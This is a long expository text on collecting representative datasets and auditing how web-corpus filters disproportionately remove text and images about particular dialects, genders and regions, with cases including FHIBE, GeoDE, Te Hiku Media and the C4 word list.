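Real datasets are less even than this example. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images. The largest group has 1,129 images and the smallest has one. The main subjects contributed about six images each, so nine images may show only two people, too few to tell us much about the whole group. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which models performed best and worst, they included only groups with at least ten people and applied a stricter test of significance to account for the many comparisons.

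A builder who can collect only 10,000 images should pick a few groups in advance. Five regions with 2,000 images each would give a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points for each region. Small combinations of groups are still worth checking for problems, but the builder should collect more images before treating a bad result as real.

### Recruiting people

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a dataset covering 81 countries. Its entry requirements excluded many people in those countries, because participants had to pass a short English test and submit pictures taken with a fairly recent digital camera or phone. The project also excluded residents of mainland China, sanctioned countries and four American states. Lower-middle-income countries supplied 71.5% of the images and low-income countries 0.3%. The team aimed for roughly equal numbers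 in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people.

The English test avoided the risk of a bad translation, which can distort the instructions or even what a person has agreed to. Several of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees worked across languages and faced that risk. But every such shortcut narrows the range of people who can take part. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose countries partly by where their contractor, Appen, already had workers, so most of GeoDE's African images come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. One interviewee said that reaching people in the smallest regions might mean giving them smartphones first.

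Te Hiku Media began with recordings of elders, then found that it also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in the ten-day campaign that followed, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. *Kaitiakitanga* (2019), Te Hiku's own account, attributes the response to the work being led by an indigenous organisation. This explanation is plausible, since Te Hiku had been broadcasting in the region since 1990, but there was no rival campaign to compare it with.

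Van Oort and colleagues recruited institutions instead of individuals. Their largest source, municipal council documents, supplies 14.1 of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens. A model trained on the corpus will therefore learn from a lot of official Dutch and less of the language people use at home.

### Consent from individuals and from communities

Everyone identifiable in FHIBE signed a consent form, including friends who appeared beside the main subject. The invitation had to state the pay range and warn that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example in deepfakes. Software painted over bystanders, and staff then checked each image by hand. The project lost 5,855 of the 28,703 images it collected, or about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms.

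Subjects who withdraw keep their pay. Sony promises to process a withdrawal request within 30 days, issue a new version of the dataset and tell every user to delete the old one. Where possible, it will also replace the lost images to preserve the balance between groups. It can't undo results or software that others have already produced from the images.

For text, van Oort and colleagues sought permission from copyright holders. They assumed a court might treat a language model as a derivative of its training text, so they ruled out licences that forbid derivatives or commercial use. They also ruled out "share-alike" licences, which would force GPT-NL's owners to release the model on the same terms. Wikipedia has a share-alike licence, so they left it out.

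Staff were just as strict with web pages. A licence notice at the foot of a page may apply only to the icons, so they checked the largest websites by hand and dropped the rest. Seven Common Crawl archives contained about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages with some Creative Commons licence, and the corpus includes about 40 million of them. Checking licences protects copyright holders, but some people named in court rulings or old letters might not agree to be in a training set.

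Te Hiku treats consent as partly collective. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, allows use of the data only for the benefit of Māori. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku staff Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) contrasted this sharply with OpenAI's practice and criticised Whisper, which was trained on web audio.

An individual and a community can both have claims to the same data. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a synthetic voice that Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built at the University of Waikato from recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. The voice is hers under ordinary intellectual property rules, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He is discussing its guardianship with her three tribes.

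This kind of control reduces openness. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues describe Te Hiku's speech benchmark in detail in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, but withhold the benchmark itself to protect the community's authority over its language. The project therefore does well on fairness of process but less well on fairness of release, and outsiders can't easily check its results.

### Paying people, and the fraud that pay can attract

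Vendors had to pay FHIBE's participants at least the local minimum wage, and the median pay for people who submitted pictures was 12 times that. The images cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the cost per published image to about $74. That figure excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

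GeoDE cost $1.08 an image, a tenth of what Sony paid per image collected. GeoDE's photographers also received fair pay, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, but they photographed objects rather than people, so the project didn't need to collect consent forms or ancestry information from subjects. Only 0.78% of the images contained identifying information.

Better pay also gave people a reason to cheat. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, so someone could earn more by submitting a stranger's photograph. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images from 1,718 subjects that looked suspicious. They then checked a random 400 of the remaining subjects and found pictures of 14 of them online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the remaining subjects may not have submitted their own pictures. The removed images were more likely to show older people and people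 with lighter skin, so removing them worsened FHIBE's shortage of older people.

A builder who hires a vendor may not know what workers earn. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees believed the pay on their project was fair but could not get the figures because the vendor treated them as confidential. Expert labels are also expensive. Another interviewee had trouble recruiting medical specialists to label radiology images at $75 to $100 an hour.

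### A label that takes local knowledge

In most Māori dialects, the letters "wh" stand for a sound like an English "f". Native speakers in Te Taitokerau, the region around Te Hiku's station, pronounce them as "h". When a speaker there says "hakarongo" (to listen), the correct transcription is "whakarongo". A distant annotator who wrote down what they heard would leave out the "w", and might report the speaker for mispronouncing the word. If this happened throughout a dataset, a model trained on it would learn to misspell the region's speech.

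*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku nearly released a faulty version of its speech recogniser. The new version had a lower word error rate than the old one, but the station's language specialists held it back after noticing that it sometimes wrote "whakamua", meaning "forward", as "haka mua", which is gibberish. The word error rate counts this as one substitution and one insertion, the same as any two minor slips.

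The team suspected the 930 hours of English speech they had added to the training data. In English, an "h" sound is nearly always spelled with "h", so the extra recordings may have weakened the link between the local "h" sound and the spelling "wh". If so, this is another case of a new source improving the average but harming a group. The team solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of Māori speech with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed the two languages, which also lowered the overall error rate further.

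The specialists did not object to every mistake. The same version confused "ko" with "kua", but the sentences were grammatical with either word, so the team put off fixing it. A distant annotator could have counted both kinds of error but would have struggled to tell which would offend the system's users.

Local knowledge also matters when labeling pictures. One interviewee who needed labels for building styles got much better ones from people who knew the local architecture.

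### Majority vote or recorded disagreement

When annotators disagree, the usual practice is to keep the majority's answer. This works well for careless mistakes but badly when people disagree because of who they are. One interviewee said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks.

Suppose ten people judge whether a joke is insulting. Seven say no and three say yes, and those three are the only annotators from the group the joke is about. A majority vote labels the joke "not insulting", and a model trained on that label minimizes its loss by giving "insulting" a probability of 0%. If the dataset keeps all ten answers, the model minimizes its loss at 30%. But that figure still doesn't show that everyone from the affected group said yes, so the builder should also record who gave each answer, if the annotators consent.

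When several annotators labelled an image, FHIBE includes each person's answer, with an anonymous identifier and any demographic details they chose to share. Users can therefore see which labels are uncertain and decide how to handle them. In a test on 70 images, agreement between vendors was above 90% for outlines and other marks on the image but only about 70% for attributes.

At Te Hiku, by contrast, one person transcribes a recording and a senior language expert reviews it. If the audio is hard to make out, the two discuss the options and agree on a label. This makes sense because there is usually a correct answer, the word the speaker said. The joke has no single correct answer, so settling on one would lose information.

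Recording disagreement can make a dataset harder to publish. Zhao and colleagues found that reviewers may still ask for high agreement scores and take a low score as a sign of poor data, even when the builder wanted to capture the disagreement.

### Documentation and upkeep

Van Oort and colleagues publish a description and a risk level for each of their collections. The archives, for example, contain a lot of harmful language, which the researchers kept for its historical value. GPT-NL's training generally repeats text from high-risk collections less often than text from low-risk ones.

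Before approving a collection, staff also read sentences that had only just passed or failed the automatic checks. This showed them where a general rule would filter text wrongly. For example, a language detector can score a Dutch dialect as "less Dutch" and discard it. Staff therefore adjusted the thresholds for each collection.

They then checked 100 documents for personal information that the software had missed and found none. That result is still consistent with misses in up to about 3% of all documents, which could mean tens of thousands in a corpus with more than 750,000 court rulings alone.

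Maintaining a dataset needs its own budget. Datasets made of links lose items as pages disappear, and if the losses are uneven, a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced. Sony requires FHIBE's users to register, mainly so that it can tell them when participants withdraw. Hutiri and Hoag add that in a decade or more, the pictures could give an outdated impression of the places they show.

### Comparisons with models trained on web data

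Ramaswamy and colleagues compared GeoDE with ImageNet, whose images came from the web, as training data. They trained a model on 38,353 ImageNet images to name objects, then replaced 29,820 of those images with ones from GeoDE and trained it again. They also tested a published version of CLIP. The table gives accuracy on GeoDE images.

| Training data | Africa | East Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
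| ImageNet only | 62.7% | 63.3% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet and GeoDE, same total | 86.7% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| CLIP's 400 million pairs | 78.7% | 79.9% | 85.8% |

The small dataset gave better results and cut the accuracy gap between European and African images from about seven points to three. But it had an advantage, because the test photographs came from the same project as the training ones. Accuracy on European images also rose by 20 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning what GeoDE photographs look like. CLIP had no such training, and it can recognise far more than 40 kinds of object.

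Dollar Street is a fairer test because other people collected it. Adding GeoDE raised average accuracy on Dollar Street from 60% to 69% across 13 kinds of object. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but it fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. This is good evidence that 30,000 well-chosen photographs can work better than the same number from the web on a narrow task, but it does not show that they could replace 400 million web photographs.

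Te Hiku's recogniser competes more directly with web-trained models. Its word error rate on the station's benchmark fell from 27% to 10% as the team adopted a newer type of network and expanded the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. A talk at the University of Cambridge gave 14% for an early version, presumably on an easier test. The network has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million for the largest Whisper models. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine for the claim that the recogniser outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies.

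Te Hiku built both the model and the benchmark, which favours the dialect of the far north. As the model improved on recordings of elders, it got worse on FLEURS, a public multilingual benchmark. Duncan and colleagues attribute this to flaws in FLEURS, with some justification. Its Māori portion appears to have only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and its translators described heavy traffic with "taumaha", a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's benchmark has 37 speakers and consists mostly of natural conversation. But the model may also have specialised, which is what the community asked for.

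Te Hiku's dataset is smaller overall than the one OpenAI used to train Whisper, but it may well contain more Māori speech, since Whisper had less than 1,000 hours of audio in most languages other than English.

Very little data can be enough for a narrow purpose. Keegan and Eng used 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings to build their synthetic voice, though developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes the synthetic voice as the first AI voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect.

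Web data has worked better for written Māori than the image-caption experiments with Māori would suggest. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, ChatGPT and Claude now write the standard form of the language fluently. Keegan concedes that such models work well, but he objects that the companies took the text without asking and that Māori do not own the output. A builder could therefore have a good reason to collect a small dataset even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

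### Synthetic data for missing groups

Software can generate synthetic examples of a missing group, but Zhao and colleagues' interviewees were sceptical of this. One said that synthetic data may fill in some missing points, but "it's still the same underlying data distribution". An image generator trained on photographs of 50 elderly women in one region can produce 5,000 more, but its information about women like them still comes from those 50, and any stereotype in the photographs will probably reappear in the generated images.

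The objection is weaker when the builder has the pieces and lacks only the combination. Te Hiku's model used to lose text when a second person started speaking, so the team joined real recordings of different speakers to create more examples of the change. The 500 hours of mixed-language speech may have helped in a similar way, but the team added them at the same time as the 90 hours of regional recordings, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

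Van Oort and colleagues accept synthetic text if it is converted from a source they can trace, but reject text that a language model generates from its training alone. About a fifth of their Dutch tokens are synthetic text of the accepted kind. Most of these, 6.2 billion, are English and Spanish YouTube transcripts machine-translated into Dutch. Another 1.3 billion are sentences made from Wikidata, a free database of facts, which partly make up for the absence of Wikipedia.

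Translating English and Spanish speech into Dutch adds Dutch words but not Dutch experience, because the speakers are still describing their own lives. FLEURS has the same weakness, even though professionals translated it. Its sentences come from Wikipedia and mention Māori people in only four places, all about their ancestors' arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

Synthetic examples are therefore best kept for training, and a builder should check on real data that they help the intended group. They should not count towards the 384 test images per group, because high accuracy on generated pictures could mean only that the pictures are easy. The builder would still not know how the model treats real people in that group.

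## Filtering a web-scale corpus, and whose text and images are removed

Builders of web-scale corpora rely on software to filter pages, and it discards most of them, whereas the makers of FHIBE and GeoDE could look at a photograph before rejecting it. For the English corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), about half of all documents were removed because they were not in English. Quality rules then roughly halved the remainder, and removing duplicates halved it again, leaving about one page in eight.

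Successive filtering steps can remove much of a group's text even if no single step looks very unfair. If a group's pages survive each of six steps at 90% of the rate for everyone else's, the ratio of its pages to everyone else's falls to 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, of what it was.

### One page from Lagos

Suppose a nurse in Lagos publishes a page of advice on safer sex. Most of it is in English, but she quotes patients in Nigerian Pidgin. She also includes photographs of leaflets and a list of clinics. Dataset builders would put her page through roughly the following steps, though the order varies.

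Many pipelines first check the page's address. RefinedWeb's builders used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, so they could reject a page before analyzing its content. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocks whole sites. Its builders adjusted the thresholds by hand to catch more harmful sites, and accepted that they would also block many harmless ones.

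Text extraction then removes the layout and pictures and keeps the words. The nurse's leaflets are lost because their words are inside photographs. A page made up mostly of pictures may be reduced to captions and prices, which later filters tend to score badly.

Next, a language detector estimates the probability that the text is English. Builders choose different cutoffs, such as 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4. The page's quotations in Pidgin lower its score, so it might pass LLaMA's cutoff but fail C4's.

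Someone collecting Nigerian Pidgin has the opposite problem, because detectors often label it as English. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 80 annotators to label web text line by line in 109 language varieties. They used an English detector to clean the results, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because it mislabelled too many of their lines as English. They also tested eight popular detectors and found that the usual tests, which use clean text, overstate accuracy on web pages for many languages. For many small languages, the only available training text is religious, so a detector may recognise the language in scripture but miss it in a forum post. The CommonLID test may also be too easy, since they had to use existing detectors to find the text.

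Related languages cause further errors. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, so the language can't be identified from the sentence alone. *CHALIS* (2026) notes that mistaking a smaller language for its better-known relative is among the most frequent errors in web corpora.

Duplicate removal compares texts and keeps one copy of each. If another site has copied the nurse's advice, the copy that is kept may not be hers. The main audits of filters don't cover this step, so its effect on different groups is unclear.

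Rule-based cleaning filters text by its form. C4's rules delete every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which would remove the list of clinics. They also reject pages with fewer than five sentences. Another widely used set of rules, from DeepMind's language model Gopher, checks length, repetition and symbols, and requires common words such as "the" and "have". These rules suit ordinary prose better than poems, price lists or dialogue.

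A quality filter then compares the page with text that the builder considers good, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. A simple version calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is how often word *j* appears on the page, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the weight *w*<sub>j</sub> positive for words that are more common in the reference text than on random web pages, and negative for words that are rarer there. Advice in the second person and quotations in Pidgin would probably lower the nurse's score, however accurate they are. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, filters trained on Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

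A classifier can give a page a high score even if the page doesn't resemble the reference text in any important way. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that such classifiers help mainly by discarding the worst pages. They can also respond to irrelevant features such as length.

Finally, a toxicity filter looks for hateful, sexual or abusive content. If the filter is a list of banned words that includes "sex", it removes the nurse's page. A classifier can use more of the context, but it learns from people's judgements of what is offensive, including their prejudices.

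### The C4 word list

The best-known word list began as a way to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's builders later used it to reject every page that contained any of its words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, so the rejected documents were much longer than average. This is what simple probability would predict. If each word has a probability *q* of being on the list, a page of *L* words is rejected with probability

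$$1-(1-q)^L$$

If *q* is one in 10,000, the probability is 4% for a page of 400 words and 33% for a page of 4,000. A long court ruling can therefore fail the filter because of a single quotation.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 rejected documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be rejected. The team read a sample of these and found that the list had correctly rejected most of them, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including several about marriage or dating.

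Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The list rejected 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. They recommended against using such lists on web text.

### What website owners write about themselves

A dialect classifier's output is only a guess about who wrote a page. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues instead used what people had written about themselves. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page such as "about me" or "about us", and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and country. They then applied ten quality and language filters to another page from each site.

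Because the filters use different scales, the comparison is based on which sites scored in each filter's top and bottom tenths. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in each tenth.

| What the filter compares pages with | Often in the top tenth | Often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
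| Wikipedia | Sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| English text (a language detector) | Missionaries (31%) | Lighting designers (19%) |

The quality filters largely sorted pages by topic. Reddit users link to many pages about software and games, so a filter trained on those links gives game developers' pages high scores. Home inspectors' low scores are not evidence that they write badly. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

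Gopher's rules rejected 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. The topic made a much bigger difference, with rejection rates of 47% for women's fashion and 19% for law. Many fashion pages were mostly pictures and product names, so text extraction left little of them.

One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Some pages were partly in another language, while others were in English but full of local names. Eastern Asia also had many sites about industrial equipment, which scored badly everywhere. But the language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. A country's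 wealth did not significantly predict its pages' scores.

Lucy and colleagues add that removal is not always harmful, since some people would rather keep their writing out of training data. But filters don't take these preferences into account, so they can discard the work of people who would have agreed to its use and keep work from others who would have refused.

### Educational value or Wikipedia style?

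Many dataset builders now score pages for educational value. They have a large language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller model to predict those grades, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. They keep pages that score above a threshold, often 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these small classifiers on 100,000 web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Between 5% and 7% of the pages passed a filter with a threshold of 3 only after they were rewritten. In a separate test of one classifier, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas.

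Some of the increase may be justified, since rewriting a messy web page can make it easier to learn from. But a filter that measured only educational content should give the same facts nearly the same score, however they are worded. The nurse in Lagos might get her advice into a corpus by making it sound like an encyclopedia, but she would lose the patients' own words.

The large model's grades may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked three students to grade each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

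### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many but not all African Americans. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, using the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues.

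| Corpus | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu, selected for educational value | 0.0009% |

The dialect's share is 200 times as high in RedPajama-v2 as in FineWeb-Edu, but those corpora differ in more than their filters. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison because FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb, and the share falls about thirtyfold between them. The C4 word list accounts only for the drop from 0.11% to 0.07%, so the dialect was already very scarce before C4's builders applied the list.

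These percentages are rough because RedPajama-v2 is so large that Deas and colleagues examined only a sample. Their margin of error runs from 0.09% to 0.27%, but dividing the number of documents they found by the number they sampled gives about 0.39%, which is above that range.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the documents it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share in C4 could therefore be well below 0.07%, unless the classifier missed many real examples. Some of the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu may also come from removing junk that was mislabeled as the dialect. The same errors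 probably affected the 42% rejection rate from 2021.

The text that remains often represents African American Language poorly. Of the C4 documents that contained features of the dialect, the annotators judged that 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person at all, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents classified as African American Language in C4 shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but not how people usually talk to a chatbot. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% stereotyping, but they agreed so little on these two questions that these figures are much less reliable.

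Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English. Dialect may not explain all of this gap, because the pages in White Mainstream English were about 50% longer, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages usually score higher. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so even a filter based on encyclopedic writing does not always disadvantage the dialect.

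Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations in African American Language than to tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. This is consistent with the low share of African American Language in C4 even before filtering with the word list.

### Transgender people and women

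The C4 word list is still in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared it with newer tools in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four filters for training data and three moderation models, which check users' messages to a finished system and its replies. The text came from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl. The table gives the percentage of sentences each tool flagged, grouped by the people mentioned.

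| Tool | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list (as in C4) | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 20.5 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Hate-speech classifier (HateBERT) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Moderation model (Llama Guard) | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| Moderation model (MD-Judge) | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
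| Moderation model (Qwen3Guard) | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the sexual-word list and the moderation models. The other three filters treated the groups almost equally, or flagged transgender people slightly less often.

The percentages come only from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about transgender lives the list would remove, or which group would lose more. Suppose the web holds 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. At least one filter flags 100 sentences about the first group and 300 about the second, and the word list flags 77 and 146 of these. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 77% for the first group and 49% for the second, but it removes nearly twice as many sentences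 about the second.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, avoided this problem by starting from unfiltered text. They found people's names in five samples from Common Crawl and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each filter would remove.

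| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list removes women at nearly twice the rate of men, but the quality filters remove far more text and remove men more often. Women make up 21.5% of the people named in the unfiltered samples. By these figures, their share would fall to 21.2% after the word list and rise to 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most therefore holds for toxicity filters but not for quality filters. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata and has no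 separate figures for transgender people.

#### Would people remove the same sentences?

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences from the 2026 audit they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep as health information.

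This is good evidence that filters flag a lot of harmless text, but 88.5% is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, and those are more likely to be doubtful cases. Two students also can't represent everyone with a stake in the answer. They gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46.

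### Removing pictures by the language of their captions

Builders of image-text datasets often keep only pairs with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this filter by training SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, either from English pairs alone or from pairs from the whole world. In one version of the worldwide data, they translated the captions into English so that the models differed in their training images but not in the language of the captions.

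| Accuracy | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks, naming the landmark | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 23.2% | 36.5% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It also had a larger accuracy gap between the poorest and richest homes on Dollar Street, 32.5 points compared with 27.4. Testing only on ImageNet and COCO would have made the English filter look like an improvement. Training on the worldwide data without translation hardly changed accuracy in naming Dollar Street objects (48.8%), perhaps because the test used English names.

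A filter can also select for English unintentionally. CLIP filtering, which LAION's builders used, can do this because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection for comparing filters, and kept the 30% whose images and captions matched best. Of the English captions, 48% passed, which would raise their share of the data from 36% to about 57%.

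Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words, even though CLIP is not a toxicity filter. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Images of older women passed less often than images of older men, but images of young women passed more often than images of young men. Groups that started with fewer images also tended to lose a larger share of them, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

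Race followed that pattern less closely. By one method, images of Black people passed most often and images of Asian people least often, with White people in between. All these group labels are software estimates of who is in a picture. The differences may also come partly from the websites, since some have much better captions than others. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of site, so the filter favours pictures whose owners charge for their use.

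In the WebLI-100B filtering experiment, a CLIP filter also made a model worse at recognising where pictures came from, so the claim that filtering reduces geographic variety is fairly well supported.

### What filters catch and what they miss

Builders have good reasons to filter. An earlier audit had found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and concerns about representation could not justify keeping them. C4's word list also did some of what its users wanted, since Deas and colleagues' annotators found more inappropriate and stereotyping text in the version without it. The CLIP filter removed sexually explicit text as a side effect. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample from CommonPool, and only 11 (5%) passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs.

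But those 211 captions had got through a filter for sexual content that CommonPool's builders had already applied. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of the full collection's 12.8 billion pairs come from sites with pornographic, violent or extremist content, though not every such pair is itself harmful.

Word lists are also easy to evade. C4 still contains obscene words that are slightly misspelled or have letters replaced by asterisks. A list of sexual words or slurs also can't detect a home address. Stranisci and colleagues ran the three moderation models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. About a third of the sentences Llama Guard flagged concerned privacy, and another third concerned intellectual property. These classifications are also unreliable, since the students would have kept 91.3%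 of what the moderation models flagged.

A filter that screens for sexual words can remove a nurse's advice and keep someone's private details. Making it stricter would not necessarily help, because it still would not check for private information.

### Repairs

Builders need to measure these losses before they can correct them. Stranisci and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a word list should also publish how often it flags text about different groups. A builder can do the same for a whole pipeline by taking a random sample before any filtering, labeling the groups that matter, and recording how many documents from each group remain after each step. Starting from unfiltered text avoids the problem with the 2026 percentages. If a group makes up 0.1% of the pages, a sample of a million contains about 1,000 of its pages, enough to measure a survival rate near 30% to within three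 percentage points. Members of the group should check some of the labels, since a classifier may be counting rappers' names.

Few developers publish details of what their filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. Dodge and colleagues set a better example by releasing C4 in three versions with different levels of filtering, so that others could study what was removed. RedPajama-v2 includes filter scores with its pages, so users can decide for themselves what to remove.

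Some losses have fairly direct remedies. A builder can run language detection on each line, so that a few quotations in Pidgin don't cause a whole page to be removed. Adding health advice and conversation to a quality filter's reference text would make the filter less likely to reject text for not resembling Wikipedia. Language communities can also help choose sources. The builders of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, held workshops with such communities to list websites to include.

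If the filter has to stay as it is, the builder can reweight what survives. Let *r* be the share of all documents that pass and *r*<sub>g</sub> the share of group *g*'s documents that pass. Giving each of the group's surviving documents the weight

$$w_g = \frac{r}{r_g}$$

restores the group's original share. For African American English and the C4 word list, this is 0.92 / 0.58, or about 1.6, so the model would see each surviving document 1.6 times as often.

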